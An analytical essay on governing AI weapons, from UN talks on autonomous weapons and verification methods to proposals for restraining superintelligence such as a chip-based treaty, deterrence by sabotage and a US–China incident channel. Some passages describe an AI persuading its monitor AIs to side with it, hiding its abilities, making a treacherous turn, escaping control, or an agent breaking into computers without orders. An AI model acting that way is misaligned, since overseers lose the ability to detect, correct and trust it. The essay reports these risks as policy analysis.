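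This goes further than the previous mandate, because the experts now have to write the instrument itself rather than a list of its elements. In *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this step a "significant achievement", though she conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted binding rules by the end of 2026.

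The experts have only 20 days over two years to write a full text, after spending 30 days on the elements alone, and they have yet to settle the hardest questions. The 2028 deadline is for their report, not for a treaty. Even if they recommended a protocol, the CCW's members would have to adopt it by consensus, and each country would then decide whether to join.

### How the consensus rule weakened the text

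Any of the CCW's 128 members can block a decision by objecting to it. Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the final days closely. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a plan with majority support lost its main parts:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.
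2. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the central terms in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law.
4. Overnight, this became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
5. At about 2 a.m., the draft still said "negotiate", and still mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.
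6. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold takes a side in the dispute, and his claim that the Russian delegate lacked instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations is second-hand. But other accounts support the main point. Thöni confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, and Farge also reported that Russian opposition had weakened the outcome.

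The treaty's supporters made most of the concessions because they had more to lose if the conference failed. The expert group's mandate was about to run out, so without a deal they would have lost their only formal negotiating track, while Russia would have kept the freedom it already had. Under a consensus rule, the state most comfortable with no agreement has the strongest bargaining position, and the others have to make concessions to get its consent.

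The rule also lets a state obstruct the work before anyone discusses weapons. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The conference never adopted an agenda and couldn't carry out its usual review of how well states observe the convention. Nakamitsu found the missed review especially regrettable at a time of growing civilian casualties. A year earlier, members had held a shortened annual meeting without a general debate, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* timed it at 31 minutes.

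UNODA's *What can be done to support meaningful and inclusive disarmament outcomes* (2026) notes, however, that many people regard decisions reached by consensus as more legitimate and more universal. A rule that the United States, Russia and China had all accepted would matter more on a battlefield than one written by countries that make few weapons. It is unclear whether such a rule could be strong enough to change what any of them does.

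### What a treaty outside the CCW would gain and lose

States that want a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, in a separate conference open to any willing government or in the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a text. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, the Assembly adopted it by vote within days.

Supporters would benefit because no single opponent could remove the prohibitions. They could include the two bans that the expert group left out, and finish sooner. Løvold thinks they now have no other choice.

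Several governments, including some that favour a treaty, warned in September against moving the talks. South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate but feared this would deepen divisions. India worried about parallel sets of rules. If two texts had different definitions, a government could choose whichever suited its weapons, much as Britain and the United States once used "autonomous" for different things.

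An outside treaty would also probably lack the countries whose weapons matter most. Russia and North Korea opposed the October resolution, and China abstained. If Japan joined a treaty and none of these three did, it would have to observe limits that its neighbours could ignore, according to 日本時事新聞.

But this disadvantage is smaller than it seems, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. Even the protocol on blinding lasers, one of the convention's successes, had 111 of a possible 128 parties in May 2026. Russia could accept the text of a new protocol in Geneva and never ratify it, so the consensus rule lets a state weaken obligations that it may never take on.

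If the talks moved outside the CCW, they would mainly lose influence over the major powers. Those countries' officers and engineers would no longer help write the rules, so their governments could more easily dismiss the rules as impractical. A treaty among 100 countries could still affect more than their own armies, because members could refuse to buy, sell or make parts for banned weapons and could prosecute suppliers. These measures would be especially useful against small drones, because the UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminal organisations may soon be able to obtain autonomous weapons that target people. They would do much less about a war between two countries that had stayed out of the treaty and could make their own weapons.

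### Which earlier ban is the best guide

People on different sides of the debate cite different precedents, and each supports a different strategy.

| Agreement | What helped it | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The main powers joined, and their armies had found little use for the weapons | It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining |
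| CCW protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Armies didn't yet depend on the weapons, and the ban was narrow | It has no inspectors either, and does not cover blindness as a side effect of lawful laser use |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Willing states negotiated without a veto, and members destroy their own stockpiled mines and report on their progress | The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and some members have left |

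#### Blinding lasers

The International Committee of the Red Cross likes the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent because states acted before armies had used the weapons widely. The ban covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so governments could keep the ones that measure distances and guide bombs. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could work similarly, since armies could keep the systems that shoot down missiles.

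Soldiers who can't blind an enemy with a laser still have plenty of other ways to fight, but Ukraine and Russia have few good alternatives to autonomy when the enemy jams their drones. States have therefore largely missed the chance to ban autonomous weapons before anyone depended on them.

#### Landmines

The landmine precedent appeals to people who want to move talks on autonomous weapons out of the CCW. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on mines but wouldn't ban anti-personnel mines. Canada and other willing governments then negotiated a separate treaty banning them, which they finished the following year. More than 160 states eventually joined, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. For many years the treaty also seemed to influence some countries that hadn't joined, and the United States almost completely stopped using the mines.

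The success of the Mine Ban Treaty depended on governments believing they could do without anti-personnel mines. After Russia invaded Ukraine, some stopped believing this. The United States supplied such mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty. A ban on autonomous weapons could lose members near Russia for the same reason.

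#### Biological weapons

Aguirre prefers the comparison with biological weapons because he considers cheap anti-personnel drones to be weapons of mass destruction. Major powers already have enormous destructive capability, so they have an interest in preventing weak states and terrorists from acquiring a cheap version. The United States renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, before the treaty existed.

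This argument works best for the drones Aguirre has in mind, swarms built to kill crowds. Armies would give up little by renouncing these swarms, since they have other ways to destroy a city. The argument works badly for drones that select tanks or artillery, because such drones are useful against legitimate targets every day of a war. The Soviet programme also shows that a government may sign a treaty for appearances if nobody can inspect its laboratories.

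The landmine treaty is the closest precedent for a general ban on autonomous weapons, because armies value both kinds of weapon, cheap versions are easy to produce, and the leading military powers object to a ban. A narrow ban on autonomous weapons designed to kill civilians in large numbers would have better prospects, and the ban on biological weapons is a reasonable guide to it. The prospects for the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people fall between those of the general and narrow bans, because infantry have become one of the main targets of drones in Ukraine.

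### Checking software that anyone can change

Suppose two drones have the same frame, camera, computer chip and explosive charge, and software on each marks anything that looks like a vehicle. The only difference is that one drone's software waits for a pilot to choose a target from the marked objects, while the other's chooses the target itself. An inspector who photographed, weighed or dismantled the drones would find no difference, and the owner could turn the first into the second with a software update that takes a few minutes.

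Inspectors could try to read the software. If a state had 10,000 drones and 1 percent carried forbidden code, checking 300 at random would find at least one drone with that code about 95 percent of the time, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. But a state could load lawful software before the inspectors came and replace it after they left. Armed forces would also resist showing their code to foreigners, since an enemy who knew how a drone recognised tanks could disguise its own tanks to avoid detection.

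#### Records of each attack

States could instead prove afterwards that a person had controlled each attack. The drone and its control station would record what the operator saw and when the operator chose the target. A computer would then calculate a hash of the record, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint, and the government would send only the hash to an international body. If somebody later alleged that a machine had chosen the target, the government would have to produce the record, and inspectors could recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the record.

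This method protects secrets well, because nobody can reconstruct the video from its hash, but it doesn't prove that the record was genuine. A government could fake the operator's input before calculating the hash, or submit nothing for the attacks it wanted to hide, so inspectors would need separate evidence that an attack had happened. A record of an operator clicking "approve" also wouldn't show whether the operator had thought about the decision. Jamming is another difficulty, since the case for autonomy is clearest when the drone can't send anything back.

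#### Evidence outside the software

Some evidence is harder to change, such as the missing antenna on the Zaporizhzhia drone, which showed that nobody could have been flying it remotely when it struck. Wreckage can help identify a weapon after an attack, but explosions often destroy the computer, and a drone with an antenna may still have chosen its own target.

A treaty could also limit things that inspectors can see. For example, states might agree not to build large stocks of small drones with anti-personnel charges, whether a person or software selects the target. Such a rule would be much easier to check, but it would prohibit many remotely piloted drones as well, so armies that rely on them would probably reject it.

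Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose placing independent observers in command centres, which would provide better evidence of how officers make decisions. This seems realistic for a peacekeeping mission or a close alliance, but a government fighting for survival is unlikely to let outsiders watch it select targets.

A treaty needs more verification when states could gain more by cheating. States accepted the ban on blinding lasers without inspections because a secret stock would hardly change a war. A secret autonomous mode might give an army a larger advantage if it let thousands of drones keep attacking after an enemy had jammed their links. But an army can't rely on untested software. It would have to run exercises, write instructions and train crews for the autonomous mode, and each of these would create witnesses and documents that could expose the cheating. Verification could therefore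 make large-scale preparation risky, even though it couldn't rule out a hidden software update.

### Limits that don't need a treaty

#### Directive 3000.09

National rules avoid much of the verification problem because a government can inspect its own weapons. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, senior officials review most new American autonomous weapons. They check, among other things, whether commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force and whether realistic tests support the claims made for the weapon.

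The directive is weaker than a law. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, which is also when pressure to field an unreliable weapon would be greatest. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, though it must notify the defence committees within 30 days. Other governments can read the directive, but they usually can't see how officials applied it to a particular weapon.

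#### Political declarations

In 2023, the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The endorsing states promised to test military AI, train the people who use it and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. A separate series of summits on military AI has produced similar promises, but support from the largest powers has declined. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed the final declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

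Such declarations can help like-minded armies develop common habits, and a state may find it awkward to abandon a public promise. But nobody checks whether states keep their promises, which are general enough to allow most existing weapons. The American proposal in Geneva for voluntary exchanges about how states apply humanitarian law would go a little further, because other governments could question what they were told.

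#### Suppliers' terms

A company can sometimes impose a limit that governments won't. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current models weren't reliable enough to control such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes and objected to a private company restricting military operations.

Anthropic challenged the government's decision to label it a "supply-chain risk", and in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures against the company. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation made under another law. These first rulings were provisional and did not settle whether the government had acted lawfully.

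A supplier may know better than its customer when a model is likely to fail, and engineers shouldn't have to sell a product for a use they consider unsafe. But voters can't remove a company's managers, and an army can't easily plan operations around terms the supplier might change. Elected governments would be better placed to set the limit, if they were willing to.

Even a complete court victory for Anthropic would restrain autonomous weapons only slightly. A court could stop the government from punishing the company, but the Pentagon could still buy models from competitors with looser terms, and it has already arranged to do so. Many companies can supply the small models that guide drones in Ukraine, so no single company could cut off the supply.

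## Whether the step to superintelligent weapons can be governed

Arms control usually starts with an object built for war, such as a warhead that inspectors can count. A superintelligent weapon might never exist as a separate object. A company could train a general-purpose model to do research for paying customers, and a government could later order the same model to break into an enemy's networks or design new arms. Nobody would have to start a weapons programme, so inspectors would find no arms factory or test range.

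Rules on autonomous weapons would not cover a model that only designed new arms. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation, which might include sensors that reveal hidden nuclear submarines or defences that stop an enemy from striking back. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an advocacy essay in Persuasion, adds that existing security agreements assume people control the most dangerous weapons.

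Governments can restrict who uses a finished model. According to the same essay, the Trump administration once used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, a scaled-back public version of Anthropic's Mythos. But export controls don't limit what a government does with a model made in its own country. The main proposals for governing superintelligence therefore try to control other things, such as the chips used to train it or the rivalry that makes states want it.

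### A treaty that inspectors check through chips

Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from very few factories. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base a draft treaty on this fact in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

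The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is prohibited.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list. This works like a licence.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without permission.

Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in 2025, took about three times as many operations as the upper limit would allow. People could keep running existing models but could not retrain them on a large scale.

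#### What inspectors could see

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared data centre within 120 days. Inspectors could count the chips there, install tamper-proof cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun some of the declared work to check that the results matched. Training a model sends much more data between chips than running it does, so inspectors could require slow connections that make large-scale training impractical. New chips would be fairly easy to track, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

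Hidden data centres are a harder problem. The table's middle column gives Scher and colleagues' rough estimates of how easily states could find them. They also calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the prohibited level. The other times follow from that figure if larger clusters are equally efficient.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Could states find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
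|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | About 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easily | About 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | About 12 days |
| 100 | Below this size, it may be quite difficult | About 4 months |
| 16 | The owner need not declare it | 2 years |

A secret cluster of 1,000 chips could thus break the limit in less than two weeks, and spies might never find it. A training run of that size wouldn't by itself produce a superintelligence. A run 100 times larger would take the same cluster more than three years, and someone might reveal the secret in that time.

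#### What inspectors could not see

Better methods would gradually make small clusters more dangerous. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, then in a little over four years an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²². Sixteen undeclared chips could then produce it in about a week.

The draft would therefore also restrict research, which is its most contentious part. Instruments cannot detect ideas, so the coalition would rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Still, a few dozen researchers working secretly for their own government would be much harder to find than a large data centre.

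Inspectors would also miss much of what makes a model a weapon. They might confirm that a data centre was running only an approved model without learning that its users were planning a cyberattack. Military sites would probably be the hardest to check, since the draft gives foreign inspectors less access to sensitive facilities. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty would need more intrusive controls on use once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. OpenAI has classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber capability, which suggests that such a model may not be far away.

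#### Why states might join or refuse

A major advantage of a halt is that it doesn't require anyone to know how to control a superintelligence. States would also have a reason to join, because only members could buy and make AI chips, under supervision.

The politics are much less promising. The United States would give up its lead, and each country would have to let the other's inspectors into some of its most valuable facilities. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to agree, and propose starting with smaller measures that build confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want the dangerous abilities that a halt would forbid, and that states will break a treaty unless someone threatens force. The draft does provide for coercion, beginning with sanctions and ending with action to disrupt a violator's project.

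### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. His co-authors were Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI. They think states can already stop one another from building a superintelligence without a treaty. A rival that builds one could endanger everyone by losing control of it, or may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control. Other powers therefore have a reason to wreck the project either way, and a state that knows this should not attempt it. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

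Their example of a ladder of sabotage has five levels:

1. Spies read developers' messages and break into their devices.
2. Agents steal the model, secretly spoil its training or make its chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or their power plants, or delete code.
4. Armed forces strike data centres or power plants.
5. The conflict widens to attacks on many data centres or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

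Hendrycks and colleagues expect the lower levels to usually be enough. They compare covert sabotage with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. A state would also struggle to protect its project. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

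#### What would provoke an attack

The ladder lists ways to attack but doesn't define what would justify using them. A government might enlarge a data centre, then let its models write more of their own code, then let them run experiments without people. No single step would obviously justify an attack, so a rival that waited for one that did might act too late.

A rival would also have trouble seeing these steps. Satellite images can show a data centre's size, but not whether the models inside are answering customers or designing their successors. Suppose a country has 20 large AI projects, one of which is a bid for superintelligence, and foreign intelligence classifies each project correctly 90 percent of the time. On average it would flag 0.9 dangerous projects and 1.9 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing such errors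 through inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site obeys agreed limits. MAIM would then depend on some of the same cooperation that a treaty requires.

Secret sabotage is also a problem because it can be hard to distinguish from ordinary training failures, which are common. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as useful cover for an attacker. But a government that blames sabotage on a software bug hasn't been deterred, and one that wrongly blames a rival for an ordinary failure may retaliate. Stealing a model can increase the danger, because two states then have it.

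#### Whether sabotage would start a war

Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM requires a state to attack first, on the basis of intelligence, before a rival's AI project has harmed anyone. A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre would also be an attack on a nuclear-armed state's territory. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest putting data centres far from cities and explaining the escalation ladder to rivals in advance. These precautions would reduce casualties and the risk of misunderstanding, but neither guarantees that the attacked state would accept the loss.

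States may also be less willing to attack than the theory assumes. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. If governments expect their rivals to hold back too, they may risk building a superintelligence.

### Winning the race first

A government that trusts neither treaties nor threats may try to build superintelligence before anyone else. Ben Zweibelson argues in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* that democracies are in an existential race, because an authoritarian state that built it first could destroy all opposition and nobody could catch up. He wants essential infrastructure on American territory, better protection against theft, and sanctions and export controls to slow China and Russia.

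The argument has some force if somebody is going to build a superintelligence regardless, because it would then matter a great deal who did. A government can also start racing without its rivals' agreement. But the plan's safety depends on the size of the lead. Following the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, Zweibelson suggests that a lead of three to six months might be too short, while one or two years could give the winner time to proceed more carefully. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both estimates are right, the United States doesn't have the lead it would need.

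Zweibelson also doubts that the winner of the race would stay in control. He considers using weaker but trusted AI systems to watch a stronger one, but warns that the stronger system might persuade them to take its side. He thinks people could not detect a treacherous turn themselves. He raises the possibility of an agreement like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which he says would have to come before anyone builds the AI "bomb". He is therefore much less confident about victory than his call to win the race suggests.

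Racing could also make officials accept dangers they would otherwise reject. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that when Manhattan Project scientists feared the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. They worry that governments in an AI race might tolerate a more than 10 percent risk of losing control, over 33,000 times Compton's limit.

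Zweibelson also thinks that some rivals might consider a nuclear first strike against a country about to win the race, because that country would be vulnerable only until it could use its new system. Export controls and secrecy might lengthen the American lead, but they could also convince Beijing that it had to act soon.

### A universal peace treaty

Carayannis and Draper, who described how a superintelligence might fight for a state or for itself, propose preventing war rather than preventing superintelligence. Under their Universal Global Peace Treaty, states would formally commit to peace with one another before a superintelligence appears. Governments would then have less reason to turn it into a weapon or to interfere with its goals for national advantage.

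This approach addresses a motive that the technical proposals do not address. It would apply equally to a drone swarm, a general-purpose model or a weapon nobody has thought of yet, and it would be worth having even if superintelligence never arrived. Other states could also detect an invasion, the clearest breach, without inspecting anyone's software.

Past treaties give little reason to expect such a promise to hold. Germany, Italy and Japan joined the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced war as an instrument of national policy, and had all started wars of conquest by 1939. Russia invaded Ukraine even though the UN Charter already forbade states to use force against each other's territory. A state that expects its neighbours to break their word will still want the best weapons it can get. A covert cyberattack would also be much harder to prove than an invasion. And the treaty would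 not bind a superintelligence that had escaped human control.

A peace treaty might be more useful alongside limits on AI than in place of them. Even modest progress towards peace between the United States and China would reduce the fear that drives the race.

### Pacing by companies and governments

Companies can slow down before governments agree to act, because they decide when to train and release their models. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

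Evaluators inside a company could notice things that satellite images and chip counts don't show, such as a model that has begun to improve its own successors. Coordinating the pace of development is harder, because a company that slows down falls behind one that doesn't. An agreement between rivals to hold back products may also count as collusion under competition law. Companies have found it difficult even to check each other's work. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI only "nearly agreed" earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models.

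On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Its measures concern how companies supervise their own work, so a government could turn a model into a weapon without breaching them.

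A company can act quickly when its own tests alarm it, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but no outside body decided how long OpenAI should wait before releasing a successor.

#### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Talks between the American and Chinese governments on the dangers of AI started badly. A large American delegation went to Switzerland for them in 2024, but four attendees told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese side dismissed runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Interest in talks revived in spring 2026, when Mythos alarmed both governments.

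After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China announced talks on AI and a communication channel for incidents. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while the Chinese State Council calls them an AI dialogue, according to the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the American title doesn't mean that the two countries have agreed to discuss limits on AI far beyond human ability. Before the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

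The channel also needs a definition of an incident. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* points out that both sides in the Cold War knew what a nuclear incident looked like, but Washington and Beijing have no shared definition of an AI incident. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested what might count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

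Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise, it could not warn the other government about them. Reporting by Chinese companies is uneven, since only five of the country's ten leading developers had published safety results with any release over the past year, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). The article argues against a grand bargain and for enough visibility to stop suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. That seems realistic, given that Chinese state-affiliated media have described safety talks as a possible attempt to contain China's rise.

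US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on or shortly before 11 November that the United States and China had begun the dialogue and were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as also expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

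A working channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent retaliation for an accidental attack. If an American company's AI agent attacked a Chinese power station without orders, Washington could tell Beijing that it was an accident before Beijing retaliated. But Chinese officials would have to believe this, and a government that had ordered the attack could say the same thing. The channel would also not slow the development of more capable agents.

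Other governments want more than this. At the UN in September, 22 political leaders called for mandatory testing, though neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories also suggested a body that could set standards and verify compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material.

### Detection, incentives and time

The table compares the proposals by whether others could detect a breach, whether a state would gain by complying, and whether the proposal would still work if the first superintelligence arrived sooner than expected.

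| Proposal | Can others detect a breach? | Does a state gain by complying? | Does it work if superintelligence comes early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on chips and training | Usually at large data centres, much less reliably in small clusters or research | Yes, if its rivals stop too, but the leader gives up the most | Only if it is in force before the decisive training run |
| MAIM | Partly, through espionage | Yes, it avoids sabotage | Only if rivals notice in time |
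| Winning the race | There is no shared rule to breach | The leader may gain, but followers have no reason to accept defeat | Someone may win, with less time to make the system safe |
| Universal peace treaty | An invasion, yes, but covert attacks often not | Yes, if others keep their promises | Probably not, because negotiation is slow |
| Pacing | Inside companies that admit evaluators, and elsewhere mainly through voluntary reports | Somewhat, through early warning, but a state that slows alone loses ground | Partly, because a company can stop quickly if it recognises the danger |

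The answers to the first two tests depend on each other. China would gain from a halt only if the United States had stopped too, and the United States would need the same assurance about China. The ability to detect a breach is therefore most valuable before one happens, when it gives each side a reason to keep its promise. The treaty on chips does best here, at least while advanced AI needs large data centres. Pacing does worse between states, because an American evaluator at Anthropic can't tell Beijing much about a classified programme elsewhere.

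Every proposal would work less well if superintelligence arrived early, but for different reasons. Scher and colleagues think states could locate large data centres within days or weeks, but that reliable monitoring built into the chips might take two to five years to develop. Sabotage fails once copies of a superintelligence are running in places the attackers don't know about. A company could stop training the same day, but only if its staff recognised what they had built and the system had not hidden its abilities from them.

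Governments may have to combine these proposals. The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods resemble the confidence-building that Scher and colleagues would start with, although neither the United States nor China has presented them as steps towards a halt. The treaty and MAIM also overlap more than their supporters' disagreement suggests, since the treaty relies on coercion as a last resort and MAIM works better with inspections.

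Knowing where advanced chips are would help with several of the proposals. Treaty inspectors would need this information to verify a halt, states practising MAIM would need it to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones, and supporters of the race would need it to enforce export controls. A shared register could therefore be a practical place to start. However, a rival's armed forces could also use the register to choose targets, so states might refuse to share the information until they trusted each other more.
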